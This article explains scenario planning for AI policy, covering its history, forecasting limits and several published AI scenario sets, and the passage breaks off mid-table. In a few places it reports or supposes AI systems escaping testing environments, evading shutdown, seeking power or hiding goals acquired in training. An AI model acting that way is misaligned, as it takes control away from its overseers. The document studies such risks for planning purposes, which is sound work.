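# Scenario Planning for AI Risk: What It Offers, Why Slow Degradation Is Hard to Map, and the Limits of Working in Words

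## What is scenario planning, and why use it for AI risk?

Scenario planning is a group of methods for judging a policy by how it fares across several plausible futures instead of one expected future. A scenario is a coherent account of one such future, not a prediction that it will happen. Armies, oil companies and banks have used scenarios for decades, and governments now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science produced five AI scenarios to support policy development (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Scenario planning appeals to governments because ministers have to make decisions even though nobody can say with much confidence how likely the various harms from AI are, when they would arrive or how bad they would be.

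To build a scenario, planners pick uncertain features of the world that affect the outcome, such as when very capable AI will arrive. They give each feature a value and work out what follows. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI strategy, defines a scenario as a combination of these values, often with a narrative attached. If there are many features, planners can use morphological analysis to list the combinations and discard those whose values contradict each other.

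Scenario planners suppose that something happens and work out what would follow. They might suppose that AI does most office work by 2035, then ask what happens to tax revenue, or to the bargaining power of people who used to do the work. A forecaster instead estimates how likely that outcome is, say 30%, and later events can be evidence against that estimate. A scenario can still be bad, usually because its events are inconsistent with one another. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a common fault, in which a proposal works only because some government or company, for no stated reason, fails to follow its own incentives. Writing the events out in order makes that harder to overlook, since the writer has to keep asking what happens next. For example, someone writing out a plan to "win the race" to advanced AI would have to say what the winner does about a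 rival who is a year behind.

Scenario planning is related to war games and worst-case stories. In a war game, people play governments, commanders or companies, and their responses to each other's moves determine the course of events. Scenario planners normally decide the course of events beforehand and keep it fixed while analysts test policies against it. Game designers often use a scenario as their starting point. A worst-case story describes one future, chosen for its severity. This is useful for deciding how large hospitals or reserves should be, but it leaves out milder futures that would need an entirely different response.

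### From RAND to Shell

Most histories trace scenario planning to Herman Kahn, who worked on nuclear strategy in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US military. Kahn described possible futures as stories, written as though by people living in them, and called these stories "scenarios". He founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and applied the technique to social forecasting and public policy. Gaston Berger developed a similar method in France during the same years, but he wanted to describe desirable futures that could guide the state.

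The oil company Shell made the method famous. Its planners sent their first oil-price scenarios to senior executives by mid-1971, according to a 2013 Harvard Business Review history of the practice, hosted by Salzburg Global. At about that time, Shell brought in Pierre Wack, head of planning at its French subsidiary and a former magazine editor, to win the executives' attention. Wack and his colleague Ted Newland wrote plausible stories about the world Shell would have to operate in. One theme was the Gulf states' role in the oil market. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Polytechnique Insights) recounts that it was becoming clear these states would dominate supply. A buyer's market could then turn into a seller's market, and the price would depend on political choices as well as on reserves and drilling. In October 1973, Arab producers cut output and embargoed several countries,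 and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months.

Wack presented this as an effort to change how managers saw their surroundings rather than as a successful prediction. He reasoned that managers act sensibly on the picture they have, even when it is out of date. In *Scenarios*, his account of the work, Wack (1985) observed that forecasts had served companies reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that errors became more frequent and sometimes enormous from the early 1970s. Forecasters tend to assume that tomorrow will resemble today. They are usually right, which builds trust in their forecasts, so that trust is highest when conditions suddenly change.

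The Shell story needs some caution because it is one company's experience, told largely by people who took part, and it supplies much of the evidence that admirers of the method cite. Scenarios can also be used to steer readers, just as a single forecast can. When OPEC, the producers' cartel, and the Club of Rome, a group of scientists and industrialists, were both describing oil as a limited resource, Shell used its scenarios to put forward a rival image of a future oil market full of innovation.

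### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Planners call a possible harm a risk, rather than an uncertainty, when they have enough evidence to estimate both how likely it is and how severe it would be. For example, if a benefits office uses an AI system to flag possibly fraudulent claims, auditors can check a sample of past flags, count the honest claimants among them, and estimate how many people the system will wrongly flag next month.

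Uncertainty begins when one or both estimates become unreliable. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) gives the example of cyberattacks. Tests can show that advanced AI systems help with certain hacking tasks, but not how much more often attacks will hit an economy or how much more damage each will do. That depends on how many attackers adopt the tools and how quickly defenders adapt.

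Deep uncertainty means that experts cannot agree on the probabilities, the causal model or the range of outcomes. This is true of whether humans will keep control of their affairs as AI advances. Some researchers expect systems that surpass human abilities in general and that people may be unable to control. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* instead expects AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did. It describes what it considers the median outcome and does not try to assign probabilities. It favours resilience and efforts to reduce uncertainty, and argues that drastic measures premised on uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. The two camps therefore disagree about the causal model, and measures that one thinks necessary seem dangerous to the other. Averaging their probabilities would not produce a sensible policy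 for either world.

This is now close to an official view. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls many aspects of the development of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain". *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) starts from the premise that there is no agreed trajectory for AI up to 2030, and notes that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, plans with a set of plausible futures. Not every AI question is deeply uncertain, though, and a question can move from one category to another. For example, the fraud-flagging office faces uncertainty again as soon as claimants learn what triggers a flag and change how they fill in the form.

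### Why predict-then-act struggles

The usual way to plan under risk, called predict-then-act, is to estimate what is likely and then pick the best response. In the simplest version, if a harm has probability *p* and would cost *L*, a safeguard that fully prevents it at cost *C* is worth buying when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Insurers and flood engineers use more elaborate versions, and the method works well for them because they have decades of records from which to estimate *p* and *L*.

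There are few such records for AI. Régis and her co-authors note that historical evidence is limited, the models change quickly, and a system's behaviour in a controlled evaluation does not always predict its behaviour once people are using it. Convergence Analysis adds that forecasters normally begin with a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. We know of no civilisation that has been through the arrival of transformative AI, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a base rate for surviving it.

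Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, that a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% forecast of an event about whether a given action would change that probability. The formula above leaves this problem out because it assumes that the safeguard works perfectly. In AI policy, the safeguard's effect is often the most uncertain quantity, and people who disagree about *p* tend to disagree about that effect too.

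### The record of AI forecasting

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest body of expert opinion, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The median forecast for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey. The median forecast for full automation of labour moved further between the two surveys, from 2164 to 2116.

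A 13-year shift in one year would be awkward for any planner who had based a budget on the first figure. The 69-year gap in the same survey between the median dates for machines that can do everything better than people and for the full automation of work is even more awkward. Sarma and colleagues, who compared the results, report that different wordings of a single definition can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Grace and her colleagues warned that their respondents' answers were not a reliable guide to the truth, because the answers differed so widely that most of them had to be wrong.

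Opinions about danger also vary widely. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% to AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave high answers. Organisers of an event at Harvard later asked their audience an adapted version of the question, and the mean answer before the discussion began was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend, along with a change in the wording and two years of AI progress. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) is at the sceptical end, and its title gives its estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can.

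*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them know little about the basic ideas of AI safety research, and that those who know least are the least worried. This may be because exposure to the arguments persuades people, or because people who are already worried go and read the arguments. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations.

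Experienced forecasters have done somewhat better than chance on AI questions, but worse than they do on other subjects. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament on AI progress from 2019, and an analysis found that its forecasts narrowly beat chance. Other analysts, looking at a different set of AI questions, thought "narrowly" was too harsh but agreed that AI questions are harder than most. Convergence Analysis, which reviews the dispute, cites a Brier score of 0.207 on yes-or-no AI questions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so 0.207 shows some skill, but not enough to base national policy on.

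In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought experts and forecasters together online. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the design. The organisers recruited 170 people, half of them specialists in the risks and half "superforecasters", generalists with a proven record on short-term questions. Participants answered 59 questions alone, then debated them in groups of their own type, and later with the other type. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work. After months of debate, the two groups had not converged on AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%.

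Those figures illustrate the problem with predict-then-act. If a safeguard costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, its expected benefit is three times its cost when the probability of that loss is 3%, but less than half its cost when the probability is 0.38%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but it can't settle the decision, which depends entirely on a probability that two careful groups, with money at stake, could not agree on.

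Both groups underestimated the speed of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected an AI system to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2035, and the experts expected it around 2030, but it happened in July 2025. This doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction, which is a different sort of question.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier as the evidence has changed. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s. Metaculus forecasts had shortened from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025, and some heads of leading AI laboratories were speaking of one to four years. The RAND team, who had language models draft most of the text and then checked and revised it, think the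 signal is stronger because the different methods moved in the same direction. It probably is, but the shift also counts against the earlier forecasts, since someone who had weighed all the evidence properly would expect to revise later about as often as earlier. A planner who assumed in 2022 that AGI would arrive in 2060 would have had to rewrite the plan at least twice.

### The UK's influenza plan

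The UK's pandemic planning before 2020 shows the risk of planning around one future. For more than a decade, the government had ranked an influenza pandemic among the gravest civil risks, and its main pandemic plan, published in 2011, dealt with influenza. The government expected a new influenza virus to spread too fast to stop, so it concentrated on coping with the consequences through antiviral drugs, vaccine contracts, and preparations for pressure on hospitals and large numbers of deaths. For any other new infectious disease, the 2017 National Risk Register allowed for up to about 100 deaths.

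COVID-19 came from a coronavirus, so the influenza antivirals did not work against it. People often passed the virus on before they felt ill, or without ever feeling ill, so isolating only those with symptoms would not contain it. Symptoms typically took about five days to appear, compared with two for influenza, which gave contact tracers more time to reach people before they became infectious. Mass testing, tracing and quarantine therefore mattered a great deal, but the UK had done little to prepare for any of them. In July 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had relied too heavily on a single scenario.

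It was reasonable to prioritise influenza, since another influenza pandemic remains likely. The damage came from the scenario's assumption that nobody could contain the disease, which shaped all of the country's preparations. A second scenario with a slower, more containable virus would have exposed the missing capacity, and such a virus was easy to imagine after the SARS outbreak of 2003. In 2016, British officials even rehearsed an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS, in Exercise Alice, and made recommendations about quarantine and contact tracing. But the national strategy stayed focused on influenza. Rehearsing the right scenario did very little good without a procedure that required someone to change the plan.

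### Resilience in place of prediction

The same reasoning now appears in advice on AI. Writing in a personal capacity, Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé published their article on OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy site, on 4 December 2026. They wrote after autonomous AI agents from several leading companies had escaped their testing environments, and during a debate about slowing AI development. They argue that governments face an evidence dilemma. Acting now means relying on limited information, some of which only the companies hold, but conclusive data may come too late to prevent the harm. Meanwhile, the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025.

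Three researchers wrote the *Short Guide to Managing AI Risks for Policymakers* with support from Mila, the Montreal AI institute. The guide proposes that policymakers stop relying only on predicted probabilities and impacts to choose an optimal policy, and strengthen society's resilience. That means reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and preserving the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. For cyberattacks, policymakers could do this without estimating how many attacks AI will add. They might replace old hospital software, separate networks so that one breach does not bring down ten hospitals, and give a regulator the power to revise its rules without waiting for a new law.

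Scenario planning is well suited to building this kind of resilience. Money is limited, so a ministry has to decide which weaknesses to repair first, and working through several different futures is one way to find the weaknesses that recur. The pandemic is a warning here as well, because Britain had invested in resilience by stockpiling influenza drugs, but these prepared it only for influenza.

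People can accept deep uncertainty without favoring early action. Howell (2024) draws much the same distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. She argues that regulation built on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for specific uses to general ones, along with ways to redress harm after it occurs. That approach seems right for a wrongly refused loan, but it is much weaker for harms that nobody could redress afterwards. The dispute between Howell and advocates of precaution is largely about how many AI harms are of that kind.

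### What forecasters say in reply

Forecasters can fairly say that prediction has failed more for some questions about AI than for others. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the date of AGI from the inputs that drive AI progress, and find predictive signal in several of the inputs. Trends in computing power follow from the economics of hardware. Capital investment reflects the judgement of people with their own money at stake. Scaling laws, the regularities that link a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training, have held up empirically. A government deciding on electricity supply or on staff for an AI testing body over the next two years would be unwise to treat all futures as equally likely.

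Forecasters can also argue that estimates are still useful when people disagree. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* borrows an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which ten advisers each tell a president that an operation has a 70% chance of success. The president should settle on 70% if the advisers all used the same evidence, but should be more confident than any of them if each used different evidence. Starting from even odds, two independent pieces of evidence that would each justify 70% together justify about 84%. Tetlock found that moving combined forecasts closer to 0% or 100% in this way made them more accurate in a large US government forecasting tournament.

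The technique depends on advisers having different facts but leaning towards the same conclusion. AI experts often meet neither condition. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Because they interpret the same evidence through different theories, no formula for pooling evidence will reconcile them.

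If one policy worked in every scenario, planners could choose it without judging how likely each scenario is. But Convergence Analysis, which advocates scenario planning, concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone must judge which scenarios are likelier. Robust decision making, which searches for policies that perform acceptably across many futures, can delay and narrow that judgement. But if a licensing regime for AI developers does well when progress is fast and wastes money when progress is slow, a minister who adopts it has made a judgement about how likely fast progress is, even if nobody has stated a probability.

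Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They need only judge that it is plausible, consequential and demanding to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues propose a similar approach to AI, in which forecasts help planners choose and arrange scenarios, and forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy. This is sensible, though calling a scenario plausible is itself a rough judgement of its probability. Planners also give zero weight to any future they leave out, as Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy did with a dangerous but containable coronavirus.

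## How are AI scenarios built?

Planners decide which futures to leave out as they build scenarios. They start by choosing the critical uncertainties, which are factors that strongly affect the outcome but whose course is unknown. They turn each one into an axis by describing its extremes, combine positions on the axes into possible worlds, and discard any that are self-contradictory. Then they select a few of the remaining worlds and write a narrative for each. AI scenario teams differ mainly in how many axes they use and how they narrow hundreds or millions of combinations to the handful that a busy official will read.

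### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office built its first set of scenarios, which it developed in 2023 and published in April 2025. More than 70 experts took part. The office combined workshops with morphological analysis.

Its analysts started with five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and what constrains it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries deal with one another. For each, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Choosing one outcome for each uncertainty gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

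The analysts then compared every outcome with every other and dropped the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Dropping a pair eliminates every world that contains it. If planners decide, say, that AI cannot both stall and spread into every part of the economy, they can cross out 8 of the 32 worlds. Five two-ended axes give 40 pairs, so it would be quicker to read through the 32 worlds. Comparing pairs becomes more efficient as axes are added, because a design with *n* axes and *k* positions on each has *kⁿ* worlds but only *k*² × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Six axes with five positions each give 15,625 worlds and only 375 pairs.

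However, checking pairs can miss some contradictions. AI might do most office work, stay under close human control, or need very few supervisors. Any two of these could be true together, but probably not all three.

The comparison ruled out 19 combinations because they did not seem to make sense, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. The eight they dropped were also coherent futures, and a policy could do well in all five scenarios the office kept but fail badly in one of those eight.

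### What the 2026 edition changed

The office published its new edition in June 2026, keeping the original uncertainties, which it judged still held, but making some changes after peer review. The old axis for AI use had covered both how widely people use AI and what happens to jobs, which made it hard to describe firms that use AI everywhere and keep most of their staff. The office therefore made labour displacement a separate, sixth axis. It also moved constraints, such as shortages of computing power, into the capability axis.

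Scales from 1 to 5 replaced the pairs of extremes. The ends of each scale are relative to 2026 and to what could plausibly happen by 2030. Even a 1 for capability means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026, and some malicious use can still occur at a 5 for security. High scores are not always good, since a 5 for labour displacement means that AI mostly replaces workers instead of helping them.

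| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code, but organisations give it little autonomy, and job losses fall mainly on junior staff. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable but causes far more disruption. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly match the best closed ones, so AI is cheap and many countries compete. Attackers gain more from this than defenders, and operators occasionally lose control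 of a system that then evades shutdown.

In both middle scenarios, AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In Augmented Growth, people still review and direct that work, unemployment stays stable, and allied countries agree on safety standards after some dangerous incidents. In Transformation Economy, two US companies supply the systems that most people rely on. British firms automate quickly, only half the people they replace find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad.

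Take-Off describes AI that outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system acquired hidden goals during training, and its operators dismiss the warning signs because they are in an arms race with China. Unemployment rises above recession levels while the economy grows rapidly.

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, as do Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which helps officials see how much depends on factors other than technical progress. Take-Off is the only scenario with a capability score of 5, and it also has the worst scores for security and cooperation. If a policy fails there, officials cannot tell from the scenario alone which of these was responsible. The set also lacks a scenario in which AI is very capable but few organisations adopt it. The office acknowledges that this could happen, although it generally assumed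 that greater capability would lead to greater adoption.

Some of the scenarios' content comes from the narratives rather than the axes. For example, both slow scenarios include a fall in the AI market in 2028. An official who tests a spending plan against Slow Burn is therefore also testing it against a financial shock, even though no axis requires one.

### Why the UK scenarios omit UK policy and probabilities

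The office left out UK government policy interventions so that departments could test their own policies against the scenarios. If Slow Burn already contained a British licensing system for AI developers, officials could not use it to find out what licensing would add. The scenarios are therefore not forecasts of how Britain will fare, and the office notes that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

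The separation is imperfect. In Augmented Growth, the countries that set shared safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK. Britain has apparently already pushed for such standards in this scenario, though whether it should is a question an official might want to test.

The office also left likelihoods out of scope, arguing that scenarios are for deep uncertainty, which planners cannot resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. It expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios, or to move from one to another, so giving the five scenarios probabilities that add up to 100% would not mean very much.

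The office still makes some judgements of likelihood. In its key findings, it expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. It must therefore consider Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete at that level, less likely than the scenarios with concentrated markets. Stating this beside the scenario would probably help departments.

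### Simpler designs

Many planners use only two axes. Taking both extremes of each gives a grid of four worlds that is easy to remember and discuss. Planners can also add middle values, as Convergence Analysis does in a three-by-three grid based on work by others. One axis, from the economist Anton Korinek, is the time until AGI: about five years, about 20 years, or business as usual. The other, from the AI company Anthropic, is how difficult it will be to make AI safe, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases. An analyst can reason through nine worlds one at a time, and Convergence Analysis thinks this approach stays manageable up to about four to six parameters.

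A small grid omits every factor that isn't one of its axes. The grid above has no axis for who controls AI or how employers use it. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy could easily fall into the same cell, although unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other.

A grid does preserve the interaction between its two parameters. Most people worried about AI would rather have 20 years to prepare than five, and would prefer that safety turned out to be easy. But if safety is easy, it might be better for AGI to arrive sooner, because people would get the benefits earlier at little extra risk. The preferred date depends on how hard safety is, and an analyst who considered the two questions separately would miss this.

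Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield accepted that loss in a study of whether EU competition law could still be enforced as AI develops. They used five parameters, four with three values and one with six, which gives 3⁴ × 6 = 486 combinations. They took the parameters one at a time, so they had to judge only 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 values.

The shortcut works when effects add up, so that the result of values *x* and *y* is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*). It can fail when there is another term, *h*(*x*, *y*), that depends on both. Hua and Belfield set out their reasoning in Verfassungsblog's *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), a short version with six variables. They argue that, all else being equal, regulators would find it harder to enforce the law against companies with more capable AI, which could help hide a cartel or the extent of a company's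 market power. They also argue that regulators would find it easier to prove market power if one developer dominated. If one developer dominates and also has AI good enough to conceal its conduct, the two conclusions point in opposite directions, and analysing them separately gives no way to combine them. Hua and Belfield do warn of one such interaction, in which a monopoly could lead to concentrated wealth and power that weakens enforcement.

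### The Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with a similar number of combinations but kept the parameters together. Its *The future of AI* contains five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios are Plateau, in which AI runs into technical limits; Big AI, in which a few companies dominate; Diplomacy; Arms Race; and Take-off.

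The researchers began with 25 parameters that could change a major policy or investment decision. They kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of each other and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have signed a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

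The Centre for Future Generations then ruled out certain pairs and triplets of answers, four of which it describes. For example, it excluded an escalating US–China race for AI supremacy without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not treat AI as so urgent unless it was speeding up its own development. Applied as written, the four exclusions leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The researchers grouped the remaining combinations into about ten archetypes, a number they chose partly to avoid overwhelming readers. Most of the narrowing from 210 to ten therefore came from judgements about which differences between worlds were important, and the researchers acknowledge that they lost some variations as a result.

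The researchers also excluded some scenarios for reasons other than logical inconsistency. They left out powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse because they thought misuse was more relevant to policy, although they did not consider its absence unlikely. This choice tilts the set towards harm. Another exclusion probably removed more than they intended. They assumed that, without an international agreement, one developer could not be a year ahead of all its competitors while the best American developer was less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. That is true if the leader is American, but if the leader is Chinese, both conditions hold as the researchers defined them, so the exclusion also removes a world in which China leads.

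Twenty experts from outside the AI industry reviewed the drafts, and some of their comments changed the stories. The researchers had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff was also plausible. The Centre kept both as possible endings. It considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to focus on the decisions that lead to each outcome.

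The published version presents the scenarios using just two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Although the Centre had worked with nine parameters, it went back to something close to a two-axis grid to explain the results.

### Fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used 14 parameters. These include the speed of the transition to advanced AI, the region that develops it first, the strength of international governance and the main technical danger. Four of the parameters have four possible conditions and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. (The text of the paper refers to 47 conditions, but the calculation and the list of results both give 46.)

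Nobody could examine millions of worlds by hand, so the researchers surveyed people working on AI or risk, asking them to rate how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. They received 79 sets of answers about likelihood and 42 about impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. They then averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions. For instance, human-level AI had an impact score of 0.74 and a likelihood score of 0.51, while a competitive transition had 0.50 and 0.55, so the pair scored 0.62 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood. After the researchers removed duplicates and inconsistent pairs, 1,120 remained.

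An algorithm called k-means then sorted the pairs into four groups. The user tells k-means how many groups to make, and it places each item in the group whose average is closest. The researchers turned the groups into four scenarios:

- Balancing Act: countries turn inward, and advanced AI arrives only after about 2062.
- Accelerating Change: a few technology giants gain power faster than institutions can adapt, and advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
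- Shadow Intelligent Networks: general abilities emerge from many simpler AI systems working together, also between about 2042 and 2062.
- Emergence: a country outside the West achieves a sudden leap in capability before 2042, during an arms race.

This is an ingenious way to cut 15 million combinations to four, but it keeps very little information about how conditions interact. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to rate each condition independently, then averaged the ratings. As a result, replacing international cooperation (0.13 for impact) with an arms race (0.86) adds 0.365 to the impact of any pair, whether the transition to advanced AI is slow or takes a few days. Most people would expect an arms race to do far more damage when governments have only days to react, but an average of separate ratings cannot reflect that.

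The likelihood scores have a related problem. The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one, but averaging their scores gives a number at least that high. The scores are not really probabilities in any case. The three possible timelines barely overlap, yet their scores of 66%, 43% and 42% add up to 151%.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review by Koessler and Schuett (2023), classifies the study as cross-impact analysis, in which analysts use expert opinion on how events affect one another. Kilian and his co-authors did calculate correlations between the survey scores, but a correlation does not show that one event makes another more likely. The researchers could have asked experts about that directly, but 46 conditions form roughly a thousand pairs, and few experts would finish such a long questionnaire.

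K-means also groups pairs because their scores are similar, whether or not the events would occur together. Emergence combines a fast transition, an arms race, AI that seeks power and a timeline under 20 years, all with impact scores of 0.78 or more. These might well occur together, but the clustering is not evidence that they would.

### Why clusters inherit the experts' errors

Convergence Analysis cautions that the four scenarios are only as good at predicting the future as the expert forecasts behind them. Surveying more experts would not necessarily help. Suppose each rating is the sum of the true value, an error that all the experts share, and a personal error. As the number of experts grows, the personal errors tend to cancel out, but the shared error stays the same size. Clustering the averages cannot remove it either, because nothing in the ratings distinguishes the shared error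 from the true value.

For example, the respondents in 2022 thought AI with broadly human abilities was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years, so three of the four scenarios place it after 2042. Many central estimates have since moved to the 2030s. A planner who now wants to study an arrival in 2035 can use only Emergence, in which AI also leaps forward suddenly and appears first outside the West. None of the scenarios has an American company getting there in 2035 by steady progress, which many people would now consider one of the more obvious possibilities.

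The researchers knew that experts have often predicted AI badly, and said they wanted to map a range of futures rather than forecast one. That aim is reasonable, but a survey of opinion is an awkward way to pursue it. Scenarios are supposed to help when the experts are wrong, but here the experts' ratings determined which scenarios planners would see.

### Generating scenarios automatically

In October 2026, computer scientists in Scotland presented a program that uses a technique from automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, rather than ratings of likelihood. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) argue in *Polyscene* that workshops cover only the factors there is time for, reflect the biases of the experts who run them, and take too much work to repeat whenever conditions change.

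An analyst first describes the current situation as a set of facts, then lists the events that could change them. Each event has conditions and effects. In a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, a war can break out between two hostile neighbours, and a cartel of oil producers can impose an embargo if its members are acting together. The analyst can also add rules for the whole story, for example that an embargo cannot continue after the cartel splits. The analyst must also give the program each actor's goals, the outcome people conventionally expect, and the drivers, which are the facts that distinguish one future from another.

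Polyscene then searches all the sequences of events up to a fixed length and returns one scenario for each different outcome on the drivers. Diversity here means different outcomes, so a second route to the same outcome does not count as a new scenario. Scenarios are not ranked by likelihood, so the search does not favor familiar futures. Because Polyscene works with events, it also shows how each world comes about, whereas morphological analysis produces only the end state and someone has to write the story of how it was reached.

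The designers tried the program on conflicts among six countries, using data from before January 2021. Six countries make 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of war and peace. With at most five events, the program found eight scenarios, and five of the 15 pairs went to war in at least one of them. Three wars broke out among these countries by January 2026, all between pairs the program had found. Someone who picked five pairs at random would include all three only about 2% of the time, though anybody who followed the news would do better. In a second trial, on shipping, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

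These results are encouraging, but the designers already knew what had happened when they wrote the lists of possible events, and neither trial was about AI. An AI version would need a list of what can happen and what causes it, which experts disagree about. Keeping only one route to each outcome is also a drawback, because a policy might prevent a war that begins with a border incident but do nothing about one that begins with a coup.

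### Who chooses the axes?

Polyscene searches far more thoroughly than a workshop could, but Abdelwahed and colleagues still rely on the analyst to supply the drivers. Critics of scenario planning object that planners have no rule for choosing drivers. Convergence Analysis largely agrees, saying that no single set of parameters is correct and that the right ones depend on the scope and methods of the research.

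The existing designs support the critics. The Government Office for Science made job losses an axis. The Centre for Future Generations left them out because it saw them as a consequence of AI's level of autonomy. Kilian and his co-authors made the region that first develops advanced AI one of their 14 parameters, while the UK office did not use it as an axis. Each decision is defensible and changes what planners will notice. The Centre's preference for causally independent parameters comes closest to a rule, but applying it requires knowing what causes what, which planners don't know under deep uncertainty.

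Defenders of the method can reply that declaring the axes at least lets other people see the choice and challenge it. Some evidence supports this. The UK office separated jobs from adoption because peer reviewers commented on the 2023 axes, and the change made room for a scenario like Augmented Growth. The Centre for Future Generations published a list of the parameters it had rejected, with its reasons, so a reader who thinks a Chinese invasion of Taiwan should be an axis knows which argument to answer. Assumptions are harder to challenge in a single story about the future, where they are mixed in with the events.

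The reply is weaker for the later steps, because critics can point to a missing axis and explain why it matters but have much less to argue with when a panel of experts has simply voted for five combinations over eight others.

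## How is a policy tested against many futures?

Planners can stress-test policies against their scenarios by filling in a table. Each row is a policy, each column is a scenario, and each cell records how well that policy would meet its aims in that scenario. Filling in the cells takes most of the effort, because planners have to work out what, say, a licensing system would achieve if AI progress slowed after 2028. One policy is rarely best in every scenario, so planners also need a decision rule to choose between them. Sensible rules can lead to different choices from the same table.

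### Four rules, one table

In this invented example, a government is considering three AI policies. Policy A leaves developers mostly alone. Policy B requires a licence for every large model. Policy C has light rules, but developers must report what they are building and ministers can tighten the rules at short notice. Officials score each policy from 0 to 10 in three scenarios. A policy's regret, shown in brackets, is the gap between its score and the best score in that scenario.

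| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Take-off | Worst score | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 6 (1) | 1 (3) | 1 | 3 | 8.3 |
| B | 4 (6) | 4 (3) | 4 (0) | 4 | 6 | 4.0 |
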